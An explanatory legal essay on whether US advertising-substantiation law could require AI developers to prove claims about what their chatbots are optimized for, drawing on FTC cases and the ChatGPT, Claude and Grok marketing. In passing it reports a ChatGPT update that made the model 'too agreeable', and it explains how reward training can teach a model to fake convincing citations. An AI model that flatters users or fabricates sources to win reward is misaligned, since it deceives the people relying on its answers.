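# Requiring developers to substantiate claims about what their AI system is optimized for

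## The substantiation rule and how AI systems are trained

United States consumer law requires sellers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, a rule known as advertising substantiation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that polices advertising, announced the rule in 1972 in a case about a sunburn remedy and has since used it against sellers of tires, hair removers and pomegranate juice. Lawyers also call the evidence itself substantiation, and the legal standard for how much a seller needs is a "reasonable basis". A company that advertises without this evidence breaks the rule even if its claim turns out to be true.

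Optimization claims, which are statements about what a system is built, trained or tuned to favour, are an unusual test of the substantiation rule. A company may tell buyers that its chatbot is "optimized for what is most helpful to you", but buyers can't directly see whether that is true, even after reading a thousand of its answers. The legal question is whether the developer could be required to hold evidence that the system's training aims and behaviour match the claim. The FTC came close to this question in July 2026 with a proposed policy statement. According to a summary by Inside Privacy (2026), the proposal says that a developer may deceive buyers by designing a system to pursue undisclosed objectives that differ from what buyers reasonably expect. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, attacked much of the proposal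 but accepted that an express, falsifiable claim about what an AI system can do needs substantiation like any other. Requiring substantiation for optimization claims would go further, because they concern what a system aims at rather than what it can do.

### The deception test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" but does not define "unfair" or "deceptive". The FTC (1983) gave a working definition of deception in a letter to Congress, with two commissioners dissenting. Under that definition, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect that consumer's choice or conduct.

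The FTC doesn't have to show that any buyer was actually deceived. It considers the net impression of the whole ad, including implied claims, which are messages that reasonable buyers take from an ad even though no words state them. If reasonable buyers take two meanings from an ad and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. An omission is also deceptive if it makes the rest of the ad misleading. The FTC generally doesn't pursue puffery, which is vague or exaggerated praise that buyers don't take seriously.

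The FTC presumes that express claims are material (that they matter to buyers), reasoning that companies advertise what they think will sell. It has also found information material when it concerns a product's purpose, safety, efficacy or cost. A statement on a sales page about what a chatbot is optimized for would seem to be material on both grounds.

### Falsity and lack of a reasonable basis

The government can show that an advertiser failed the test in two ways, which Judge Reinhardt (1994) set out in *Federal Trade Commission v. Pantron I Corporation* for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Under a falsity theory, the government must prove that the ad's message is false. Under a reasonable-basis theory, it must prove that the advertiser lacked a reasonable basis for asserting the message, which requires determining how much substantiation the claim needed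 and whether the advertiser had that much.

The Pantron litigation illustrates how much work it can take to prove a claim false. Pantron sold the Helsinki Formula, a shampoo and conditioner for baldness. The FTC had dropped its theory that Pantron lacked a reasonable basis for its claims, so it had to show that the product did not work. It presented three experts and a placebo-controlled study. The trial judge still found that the formula probably worked for some people some of the time. The FTC won only on appeal, when the Ninth Circuit held that a product that works only through the placebo effect is not "effective".

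Pantron's evidence came mostly from happy customers. Eighteen users testified, and in a company survey of 579 customers, 70% of those who had used the product for six months or more reported good results. More than half of orders came from repeat buyers, and fewer than 3% of customers asked for their money back. None of this helped Pantron's case, because people treating their own hair loss cannot tell a remedy from a placebo. Similarly, high ratings and renewed subscriptions show that people like a chatbot, but they would probably also like one that a company had tuned to please them at some cost to its accuracy.

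### From Pfizer to POM Wonderful

The reasonable-basis theory began with Pfizer's sunburn product, Un-Burn, which television advertisements said "anesthetizes nerves". According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, Pfizer had tested the product for safety on people but had not tested whether it relieved their pain before the campaign. Its efficacy tests consisted of injecting the active ingredient into guinea pigs. FTC staff argued that such a claim required well-controlled scientific studies. The commissioners declined to require that much and dismissed the complaint, but they announced in their opinion that making a claim without a prior reasonable basis is unfair, whether or not the claim is true. They reasoned that a buyer who cannot test a product takes a risk by relying on the seller's word, and that the seller is better placed to bear that risk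 by checking the claim first.

The note's first objection was that Congress had expected the truth of a claim to decide these cases. In the debates of the 1930s, Senator Burton Wheeler had said that the FTC could ordinarily do nothing about a manufacturer who honestly believed his rayon was the best in the world. Appeals courts later upheld the doctrine anyway. The second objection, which has held up better, was that the doctrine was vague. An advertiser could weigh every factor carefully, and the FTC could weigh the same factors and reach the opposite conclusion.

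The FTC (1984) restated the doctrine in a policy statement and gave it a second footing, in deception. An objective claim, on this account, tells buyers by implication that the seller has a reasonable basis for it. Buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none. So a seller without one has misled them about the support for the claim, whatever the truth about the product. The statement also fixed the list of considerations that lawyers call the Pfizer factors:

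1. the type of claim;
2. the type of product;
3. the consequences if the claim is false;
4. the benefits if the claim is true;
5. the cost of developing the substantiation;
6. the amount of substantiation that experts in the field consider reasonable.

These factors don't all support requiring the same amount of evidence for an optimization claim. The developer designed the training and can keep records of it, so some of the evidence is cheap to produce. A false claim may do little harm if the system picks songs and a great deal if it answers medical questions. The sixth factor is the hardest to apply because machine-learning researchers have no settled standard for showing what a model favours, whereas cardiologists broadly agree on what it takes to show that a drink protects the heart.

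A seller that makes a claim without adequate evidence cannot cure the violation by gathering evidence later. The FTC may still consider the later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, whether the earlier evidence was adequate, and how broad an order should be. This rule is hard to apply to software because a claim can stay on a website for a year while the company replaces the model behind it several times. Tests of the first model are weak evidence about the fourth unless someone has checked that the results carry over.

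The Pfizer factors apply when an ad doesn't mention evidence for its claims, and largely stop applying when it does. In *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, Judge Srinivasan (2015), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, distinguished efficacy claims from establishment claims. An efficacy claim tells buyers that a product works, and it needs a reasonable basis under the six factors. An establishment claim tells them that science has shown it works. If the ad names a specific kind of proof, the seller must have that proof. If it is less specific ("medically proven", or white coats and charts), the seller must have evidence that would satisfy the relevant scientific community. The rules differ because "tests show" is a second factual claim, about the tests, and buyers who hear it give the first claim more credit. In the *Removatron Appeal* (1989), the claim that a machine removed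 hair permanently failed because the ads implied scientific support and the company had no well-controlled study. A developer that writes "our evaluations show the model puts your interests first" has also made an establishment claim and given up the more flexible standard.

POM Wonderful, a maker of pomegranate juice, and its owners had spent more than $35 million on over a hundred studies. The company's ads claimed a 30% fall in arterial plaque, based on a study with ten patients drinking the juice and nine controls. Two later randomized trials, with 73 and 289 participants, found no significant difference between juice and placebo, but the company kept using the 30% figure. Words like "promising" and "preliminary" did not make the ads acceptable, because the FTC commissioners read them as a positive spin on the results. The court upheld the finding of deception. It also upheld an order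 barring the company from claiming that its products treat or prevent disease unless it had at least one randomized controlled trial in humans, but it struck down the FTC's blanket requirement of two trials because the agency had not justified it.

POM lost in part because it advertised its flattering studies and left out the rest. An AI developer could do the same, because a company that runs hundreds of internal evaluations will have some flattering results. Orders in cases like POM's typically require "competent and reliable" evidence, meaning tests or studies that qualified people have conducted objectively using methods accepted in their field. The same wording appears in the FTC's AI cases.

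### Who can demand the evidence

The FTC can ask a company for its substantiation with an informal letter or, if necessary, a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. In the early years of its substantiation program, which began in 1971, the agency also sent public requests to whole industries. It stopped in 1984 because it found them costly and unproductive, and it now makes its requests privately to individual companies.

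The advertising industry runs its own version of the substantiation rule. The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs, hears challenges to national advertising, mostly from competitors. A challenger only has to raise questions about a claim, and the advertiser must then substantiate it, according to the trade magazine Food Safety. The NAD can recommend changes but cannot award money, as BBB National Programs acknowledged in *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*. Advertisers have reason to cooperate because BBB National Programs refers the case to the FTC if they refuse to take part or comply.

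Private plaintiffs are worse off because in most lawsuits they have to prove that a claim is false. The leading authority is a California case, *Kwan v. Sanmedica International*. Serena Kwan sued the maker of SeroVital, a supplement whose label described it as clinically tested to raise human growth hormone by a mean of 682%. She argued that no credible science supported the figure. Judge Erickson (2017), writing for the Ninth Circuit, affirmed the dismissal because California law lets public prosecutors, but not private citizens, demand substantiation. The trial judge had suggested what Kwan might plead instead, such as a study of the formula that found no such increase, or her own failure to experience one. Her complaint did not allege that she had ever taken the product. The Washington Legal Foundation (2017), a pro-business advocacy group, reported that courts in many other jurisdictions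 accept the same rule.

The ruling is open to criticism where an ad mentions proof. Tushnet (2017) pointed out that Kwan was not trying to shift the burden of proof, because "clinically tested" is itself a statement that can be false. Plaintiffs under the Lanham Act, the federal statute that lets competitors sue over false advertising, must also prove falsity, and courts applying it accept that a claim to have proof can itself be false. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Is It Time to Rethink Establishment Claims?* (2017), agreed on the principle but doubted that it is worth much money. It argued that a plaintiff who disproves the words "tests prove" should recover only what those words added to the sale, and that the seller can delete them and keep selling the product. Later that year, the Ninth Circuit (2017) said it was unsettled whether a California plaintiff can challenge "clinically proven"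 without evidence against the underlying claim.

This matters more for AI than for supplements. A plaintiff can pay a laboratory to analyse a pill. An outsider can test a chatbot's answers, but the company holds the records of what it trained the chatbot to do and why it released one version over another. Those records are the most direct evidence about an optimization claim. Someone who must prove the claim false starts without them, while someone who can demand substantiation may ask for them.

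European law puts more of the burden on the trader. Under Article 12 of the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005), member states must let courts or authorities require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim where appropriate, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. In the United Kingdom, the advertising code administered by the Advertising Standards Authority requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. The Authority may treat a claim without adequate evidence as misleading.

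### How developers train a language model

A developer would be substantiating a claim about the system's training objective, the measured quantity that training is set up to raise or lower. A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and it writes by choosing one token after another. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps to move the objective in the desired direction.

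Developers begin with pretraining. They run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust it to predict each token from the ones before. The quantity they reduce is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token $x_t$ that actually came next. Good predictions make $L$ small. Nothing in the formula mentions helpfulness, or users. A pretrained model continues text, and given a question it may well produce five more questions.

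To turn it into an assistant, developers usually train it first on examples of good answers and then on human preferences. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many thousands of such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard method the scores have to fit the choices by this rule:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

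Equal scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ predict an even split among the raters. A one-point lead for $A$ predicts that 73% of them choose $A$, and a two-point lead predicts 88%.

The reward model then stands in for the raters. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so that the full objective is to maximize

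$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[r]$ is the average score, the KL term measures how far the assistant's answer probabilities $\pi$ have moved from the original ones $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The score is a prediction of what raters would pick. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, confidence raises the score whether or not the answer is right.

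Developers also reward a model when its code passes automatic tests, for instance, or have another AI model grade its answers against written principles. So the assistant a buyer gets has usually been trained on several objectives, one after another or blended together.

The last layer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator (the company deploying the model) places before the user's message. It can set a tone, forbid a topic or tell the model which products to mention. It involves no training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the operator can rewrite it in an afternoon.

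### Four things "optimized for" can mean

When engineers say that a system is optimized for something, they most naturally mean its training objective. If a company claims that its system is "optimized for what is most helpful to you", the nearest true statement might be that training raised a score that predicts which answers paid raters would prefer, under instructions the company wrote. The company can check that statement against its own code and data, but the raters' preferences are only an indirect measure of what helps a particular user.

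A product manager who says a system is "optimized for" something may mean the business measure used to choose between versions. Suppose a company trains two candidates on the same objective, gives each to a slice of its users, and releases the one that brings more people back the next day. Neither candidate was trained on return visits, but if the company repeats this choice over twenty releases, the product will tend to drift towards whatever brings people back. The company could accurately say that it does not train its models for engagement, yet a buyer would be wrong to conclude that engagement had no influence on the product.

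The tendencies a model learns need not match its training objective, because training rewards outputs, and quite different habits can earn the same reward. If raters can't check the sources in an answer, a convincing fake citation scores as well as a real one, and the model may learn to sound well supported. The developer's records of what it rewarded therefore don't establish which tendencies the model learned.

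Finally, "optimized" may refer to the instructions a system is given at deployment. An operator could take a model trained to give impartial advice and add a line to the system prompt telling it to recommend the house brand when two products are closely matched. The developer's claim that the model is optimized for impartial advice would still be true, but the same claim on the operator's shopping page would probably be false.

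The FTC expects sellers to know the reasonable interpretations of their advertising, including implied claims, and to have substantiation for them in advance. A company therefore generally cannot choose to substantiate only the interpretation that suits it. If some reasonable buyers take "optimized for what is most helpful to you" as a statement about how the chatbot behaves, and others take it as a promise that no commercial measure shaped it, a copy of the training objective does not substantiate either interpretation.

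## What developers claim and how buyers understand it

### OpenAI's claims about ChatGPT

OpenAI has told users several times what it optimizes ChatGPT for, and its wording has changed. In an August 4, 2025 blog post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI wrote that it builds the product "to help you thrive in all the ways you want" and that its goals "are aligned with yours". Both phrases are probably puffery. It is hard to imagine a test that could show ChatGPT had failed to help someone thrive.

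Other sentences in the post are express claims, which state a fact outright. OpenAI wrote that "instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks" it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that it also pays attention to "whether you return daily, weekly, or monthly". These sentences describe how the company judges its product, and its internal records could confirm or refute them. OpenAI said it watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is only partly right, since people may also go back to a chatbot that flatters them. OpenAI had recently run into a version of this problem. In the same post, it acknowledged that an update earlier in the year had made the model "too agreeable", and said it had rolled the update back and changed how it used feedback.

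The post also includes the claim that "ChatGPT is trained to respond with grounded honesty". Literally, this is a claim about the training objective, but most readers would also take it to mean that ChatGPT responds honestly. That implied claim is about the tendencies the model learned, and the company would need different evidence for it.

The sentence "Answers are optimized based on what's most helpful to you" dates from January 16, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would test ads on ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month tiers. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it appears under the heading "Answer independence", directly after "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". Further down, OpenAI wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". This was a flat denial, whereas the previous August OpenAI had said only that it cared more about other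 things than time spent. The January announcement also no longer mentioned return visits.

The denial about time spent is an express claim and the easiest of these to check. It most naturally covers the business measures used to choose between versions, but it also covers the training objective. The sentence about ads is also an express claim. It most naturally means that, at deployment, no advertiser's message reaches the model or changes its instructions while it writes. OpenAI has since described a design that fits this reading. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the company selects ads in a system separate from the one that generates replies, so a failure in the ad service doesn't delay an answer. This is decent evidence about what happens while the model answers, but no evidence about whether advertising revenue affects which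 model OpenAI releases.

The sentence about helpfulness is harder to classify. A lawyer for OpenAI could call it puffery, because "most helpful" resembles "best" and nobody has an agreed measure of it. Sayyed made a related argument about the FTC's July 2026 proposal, that a request for marriage advice has no single best answer against which an agency could measure a deviation. But OpenAI claimed to optimize its answers based on what is most helpful, which is a statement about its own conduct rather than a claim that the answers are the most helpful possible. An engineer would take this as a description of the training objective. A buyer who has just read that ads don't influence the answers would probably take it as an implied claim, much more specific than the words, that the user's benefit decides what ChatGPT is tuned towards and the company's revenue does not.

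Both sentences reappear in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), published on February 9 as the test began. The end of the post, under "What will always remain true", adds that the answers "remain independent and unbiased", a phrase OpenAI repeated in a March update. "Independent" presumably still means independent of advertisers. "Unbiased" is a broader claim about how the model behaves, and separating the ad system from the answer system would not substantiate it. In May the company said it would bring ads to several more countries, including the United Kingdom, whose advertising code has its own substantiation rule. OpenAI was still promoting the ads principles in October, when *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) gave them their own section and put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week.

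### Claude, Grok and the limits of puffery

PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reported that the FTC quoted marketing lines from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in its proposal. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF* (2026), a submission from three advocacy groups that oppose the proposal, quotes two of them at greater length. Anthropic markets its chatbot Claude as "trained . . . to be safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI markets Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers". The groups argued that these are different promises and that buyers choose accordingly.

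Anthropic's line is an express claim about training. Like OpenAI's line about honesty, it also carries an implied claim that the training worked. "Accurate" has a checkable meaning for factual questions, while "safe" and "secure" have looser meanings.

Sayyed classed Grok's slogan, "truth-seeking AI companion", as puffery, along with "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". He is right about the last of these, but the Grok slogan is a closer call because "truth-seeking" describes an aim, and xAI appears to mean it literally. In its suit against Colorado over the state's AI law, xAI (2026) told a federal court that "only by seeking objective truth" can AI faithfully help people understand the universe. The legal question is how buyers understand the slogan, so xAI's apparent sincerity doesn't settle it, but it would be awkward for the company to argue that nobody would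 take the slogan seriously.

The slogan "truth-seeking" also has some factual content about the instructions given to the deployed system. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of system prompts, recorded several changes to Grok's over a single week in July 2025. On July 15, xAI added an instruction that responses must come from Grok's independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of xAI or its founder, Elon Musk. A buyer who read the slogan would probably object to an instruction to answer from those beliefs instead. If so, the slogan rules something out and is not pure puffery, though it is vague enough that a court could go either way.

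A single answer, right or wrong, is weak evidence for or against a claim about what an AI system aims to do. A truth-seeking system can still give false answers, and the FTC acknowledged that AI systems "purport to only strive for, rather than guarantee, complete accuracy".

Anthropic's no-advertising position conveys what Claude is optimized for almost entirely by implication. "No ads" is an express claim about the product that anyone can check by opening the app. Quartz, the business news outlet, reported that Anthropic's four Super Bowl commercials in February 2026 showed a chatbot steering people from sincere questions towards sponsored products. In one, the chatbot recommends a dating site to a man who asked how to talk to his mother. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the commercials "clearly dishonest". Viewers could infer that rival chatbots with ads distort their answers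 and that Claude has no commercial reason to do the same. Anthropic's published argument, that even ads that don't distort answers create pressure to optimize for engagement, was milder and concerned the business measures behind a product. Anthropic would need its own records to substantiate the implied claim about Claude, since a company that sells subscriptions can also tune its product to keep people coming back.

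In the days after the Super Bowl, Claude rose from 41st to 7th on the US App Store and its downloads increased by 32%. This is weak evidence that the commercial's message about ads was material, because any Super Bowl commercial might have brought in downloads, and nobody showed a comparable audience a commercial without that message.

### Whether a blog post counts as advertising

Most of OpenAI's claims come from its blog. Section 5 of the FTC Act covers representations in commerce whether or not they appear in a paid advertisement, so publishing a claim in a blog post does not by itself exempt it. But TechFreedom, a technology-policy think tank, tied the FTC's authority to commercial speech in its *Comments FTC AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) and pointed out that the statute reaches only acts "in or affecting commerce".

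The Supreme Court considered a condom manufacturer's informational pamphlets, a borderline case, in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983). It treated them as commercial speech because the company conceded that they were advertisements, they referred to specific products, and the company had an economic motive. The Court did not think any one of these features would necessarily be enough alone. OpenAI's January post has most of them. In it, OpenAI names a product, gives the price, and reassures users about a change that might drive them away. In the February post, OpenAI even invites businesses to buy ads. The August post is a little further from a sales pitch, but OpenAI wrote there that people ChatGPT helps will "decide to subscribe for the long haul".

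Published behaviour guidelines, which set out how a developer wants its models to act, are a harder case. They give no price, and researchers and critics read them as well as customers. The closest precedent may be *Kasky v. Nike*, in which the California Supreme Court held in 2002 that Nike's press releases and letters about conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech. Nike was making factual claims to potential buyers about how it made its shoes, and a developer's account of how it trains a model is similar. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it without deciding the question, so the ruling is not binding nationwide. The question is much easier when a developer quotes its guidelines on a sales page, or links to them as a reason to trust the product, because that material is then part of the sales pitch.

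### When the FTC needs evidence of what buyers understood

An express claim needs no interpretation. If OpenAI optimized ChatGPT for time spent, the FTC would not need a consumer survey to show that the company had denied doing so. Implied claims can require more evidence, and two appeals court decisions show roughly how much.

*Kraft v. FTC* (1992) concerned commercials in which Kraft said it made each cheese slice from five ounces of milk and talked about children's need for calcium. The FTC found that the ads implied a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, which was false because processing removed about 30% of the calcium. Kraft argued that the agency could not find an implied claim without evidence from consumers, but the Seventh Circuit disagreed. As Sayyed summarized the rule, the FTC may rely on its own reading if the implied claim is "reasonably clear from the face" of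 the ad, and otherwise needs outside ("extrinsic") evidence of how people interpret the ad.

In *ECM BioFilms v. FTC* (2017), the FTC used consumer surveys as evidence of how buyers understood a claim. ECM sold an additive for plastics and advertised the treated plastic as biodegradable, a word that does not by itself tell a buyer how long the process takes. According to the surveys, a significant share of people took it to mean complete breakdown within about five years. The Sixth Circuit accepted the surveys as "a valid form of extrinsic evidence".

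The word "optimized" seems closer to "biodegradable" than to the cheese slice claims, because buyers fill in both technical words with their own assumptions. OpenAI's January post is an exception, since its sentence on helpfulness sits next to the one on ads. The FTC could plausibly argue that this pairing makes it reasonably clear that OpenAI is denying advertisers' influence on training. It would have a harder time arguing that buyers who saw the same words alone on a sales page would understand from them how the company chooses between versions. Sayyed wanted the agency to produce evidence for each company and each statement separately. That is a heavier burden than interpreting slogans in a footnote, but it makes sense because the slogans differ so much.

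### How a copy test works

The standard form of extrinsic evidence is a copy test, an experiment that measures how people understand an ad. The researcher recruits likely buyers and randomly assigns them to two groups. The exposed group sees the real ad, and the control group sees a version without the disputed words. Everyone then answers the same questions.

Open questions come first, such as "What does this page tell you about how the chatbot works?" They put no ideas into people's heads, but they miss messages that people absorbed and didn't think to mention. Closed questions follow, and these ask whether the page did or did not suggest a particular statement, with "don't know" as an option. Closed questions catch more of the message. They also catch people who guess, who agree with whatever a researcher puts in front of them, or who believed the statement already. The control group contains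 the same sorts of people, so the researcher subtracts its result:

$$\text{net share} = p_{\text{exposed}} - p_{\text{control}}.$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of each group who say that the page conveyed the message.

Suppose a developer writes "optimized for what is most helpful to you" on its sales page. A researcher shows 200 people the page and another 200 the same page without that phrase. The numbers in this example are invented.

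| "The page suggests that..." | Exposed | Control | Net share |
|---|---|---|---|
| the company trains the chatbot to give helpful answers | 71% | 52% | 19 points |
| the company ignores return visits when it chooses between versions | 46% | 21% | 25 points |
| the chatbot puts my interests ahead of the company's | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| nobody instructs the chatbot to favour particular products | 39% | 35% | 4 points |
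| the chatbot works without an internet connection | 6% | 5% | 1 point |

The last statement is a decoy. Few people in either group accept it, which suggests that most were paying attention. The others correspond to the training objective, the business measure, the learned tendencies and the deployment instructions. With groups of size $n_e$ and $n_c$, the 95% margin of error on a net share is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_e(1-p_e)}{n_e}+\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n_c}},$$

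which comes to about 9 or 10 points for each of the first four rows. The 4-point result on instructions could easily be chance. The 25-point result on return visits could not, since its range runs from roughly 16 to 34.

The law sets no fixed threshold for how many people must take away a message. In a 1973 case about Firestone tires, the Sixth Circuit said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an ad misled 15% of buyers, or even 10%. By that standard, the imaginary developer's training code and data may substantiate its claim about training, but it also needs evidence that return visits did not guide its releases. An old blog post mentioning that the developer tracks return visits wouldn't help much, because a qualification has to be prominent enough to reach the people who see the claim.

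Open-ended questions would give lower figures. Perhaps 12% of the exposed group would write, unprompted, that money doesn't affect the answers, against 3% of the control group. A company would cite this 9-point difference, and the FTC would cite the 25-point difference from the closed question. The two figures measure different things, and in this case the closed question deserves more weight because few people would mention release decisions unprompted, even if they had formed an impression about them.

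The two sides would probably also argue about the control page. Keeping "Ads do not influence the answers" on it isolates what the helpfulness sentence adds, but both groups then read a message about independence, which shrinks the net share. Because the FTC judges the net impression of the whole ad, a control page with neither sentence would often be the better comparison.

### What surveys show about users' beliefs

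A copy test subtracts what people already believed before they saw the ad. In the invented example, 52% of the control group, which had not read the sentence, thought the company trained its chatbot to be helpful. Those prior beliefs matter when the complaint is that a company left something out, and measuring them requires an ordinary survey.

There is little evidence of what consumers expect. To support its view, the FTC cited a figure that more than 90% of users do no further fact-checking of AI outputs, which PPC Land traced to a Forbes column about Anthropic research. Sayyed replied that this may show reliance but does not show what people expect about training objectives. His argument is more convincing, because someone can accept an answer unchecked either because they trust the company's aims or because checking is tedious. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic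 Frontier Foundation complained that the agency had cited no surveys, studies of consumer understanding, or complaint data.

The same groups cited a survey by Neumann and colleagues, presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. The survey analysed the answers of 109 people. The 89% combines the 67.9% who definitely wanted some transparency with the 21.1% who said it depended on the situation. Some of the second group wanted to see the instructions for medical, legal or financial advice but did not care about routine requests. Only 11.9% of participants had been unaware that system prompts exist, while 43.1% knew of them and 45% had suspected something of the kind.

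One participant believed that companies may try to manipulate an AI into giving answers that benefit them. Another worried that system prompts could give users a "false impression" that the answers are "objective and unbiased", which is close to the wording OpenAI adopted for ChatGPT. The researchers offered ten possible reasons for wanting transparency, and one was to know whether answers are "optimised for speed, depth, accuracy, or else". The most popular were trust and understanding what the system can and can't do.

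These people were not typical buyers. On average they rated their own knowledge of AI at 62 out of 100, and 44% used it at least daily. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about six points around the 89%. The order of the questions probably also raised support for transparency, because respondents had read real system prompts and weighed the risks before they were asked about it, which is likely to make people want to see more. Nearly three-quarters also accepted that publishing system prompts carries security risks, so most of the support came from people who saw a downside.

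The larger limit is that the survey measured what people want to know, not what they think a chatbot is built to favour or what they take "optimized for" to mean. It also had no control group, because it was not testing an advertisement. It is therefore not a copy test of an optimization claim, and the FTC cited no such test in its proposal. The readings suggested here for the ChatGPT, Claude and Grok slogans are inferred from their wording and context, and a well-run copy test could show that any of them is wrong.

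## Enforcement over what AI products can do

The FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned claims about what a product can do, such as "98% accurate", whose meaning is clear without a copy test. The cases are a useful record of the evidence the agency found missing. In two of them, the FTC alleged that the company had also misdescribed the system's training.

### Workado's 98% claim

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and described the tool as "trained on blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more". It also presented false alarms as a strength, telling customers the detector was so good that it would flag human writing that sounded robotic.

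According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Complaint* (2025), Workado had neither built nor trained the model behind the tool. It used a free model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis and posted on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The students had trained the model, which they named "RoBERTa-academic-detector", on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts, Wikipedia entries, or text from Bard, Claude or GPT-4.

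The students had also tested the model on data they kept out of its training, and they published the results. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the results on academic text. On other text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it identified only 53.2% of AI-written passages. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain-language text, but had not tested it on either.

The two lower figures measure different things. Accuracy is the share of all passages, human and AI together, that a detector classifies correctly. If half of the test passages are human-written, then

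$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of AI passages caught} + \text{share of human passages cleared}}{2}.$$

If the 74.5% and the 53.2% came from the same evenly split test, the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human passages, whereas a coin toss would clear half. When the FTC announced the settlement in April 2025, the head of its consumer protection bureau unfairly said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", and the announcement wrongly gave the 53% as an accuracy rate. The complaint is more precise. It makes the coin comparison for a marketer who only wants to know whether a detector would catch AI-written copy, and 53.2% is the right figure for that purpose.

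The complaint contradicts Workado's statement that its training data included blog posts and Wikipedia, but its only count concerns the 98% accuracy claim. The training data mattered mainly because it explained why a result on research abstracts didn't apply to marketing copy.

### IntelliVision's training data

IntelliVision Technologies sold facial recognition software, which its parent company built into home security products. Its website promised "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp., Complaint* (2024) alleged that the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and then used technology to create variants of those images.

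In IntelliVision, the FTC charged that the training claim itself was false, in the same count as a claim that the software was among the most accurate on the market. This case is the closest of these to an optimization claim, because the agency treated a statement about how a company had trained its system as a fact that could mislead buyers, separately from how well the system worked. The agency also didn't need to infer anything from the software's behaviour, because counting the people in the training data is enough to check the claim.

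Machine learning developers commonly make variants of training images. Twenty variants of each person would have given IntelliVision two million images, so another line on its website, "trained on millions of images from across the world", might have been literally true. The FTC quoted that line, but its charge covers only the claim of "millions of faces". The distinction is fair because variants can help software handle bad lighting or odd angles but add no new people, and the company had based its claim of zero bias on the millions of faces.

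The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had no testing to support the bias claim. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that runs public tests of facial recognition, had evaluated the company's algorithms several times between 2019 and 2023. The algorithms' error rates varied with a person's sex and region of birth. They were not among the 100 best that NIST had tested on one measure, how often the software failed to match two images of the same person.

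The two-page *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) may be the most useful document in the IntelliVision case for optimization claims. Ferguson declined to say that an unbiased system must have equal error rates across groups. "Bias" might instead refer, for instance, to the developers' intentions or to how carefully they avoided artificial disparities in training. But IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, so in his view the company had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates.

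Ferguson has since become the FTC's chairman. "Helpful" is at least as open to dispute as "bias", and his reasoning would put the burden on a developer that advertises a chatbot as optimized for helpfulness without saying how it measures that. The developer could reduce the burden by making a specific claim that it could prove, such as "We train on ratings from paid reviewers", though this would be less appealing as advertising.

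### What the orders require as evidence

The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Decision and Order* (2025) bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as tests, research or other evidence based on professional expertise. The evidence must be "conducted and evaluated in an objective manner" by qualified people and generally accepted in the profession as yielding "accurate and reliable results".

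The qualified people can be the company's own employees. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado have its detector tested independently. The agency declined, replying that substantiation can include independent testing but that the order already dealt adequately with the conduct in the complaint. Allowing in-house testing is reasonable for a text detector, which anyone with some essays can check. It would be a weaker safeguard for a claim about training, because outsiders can't repeat the company's work.

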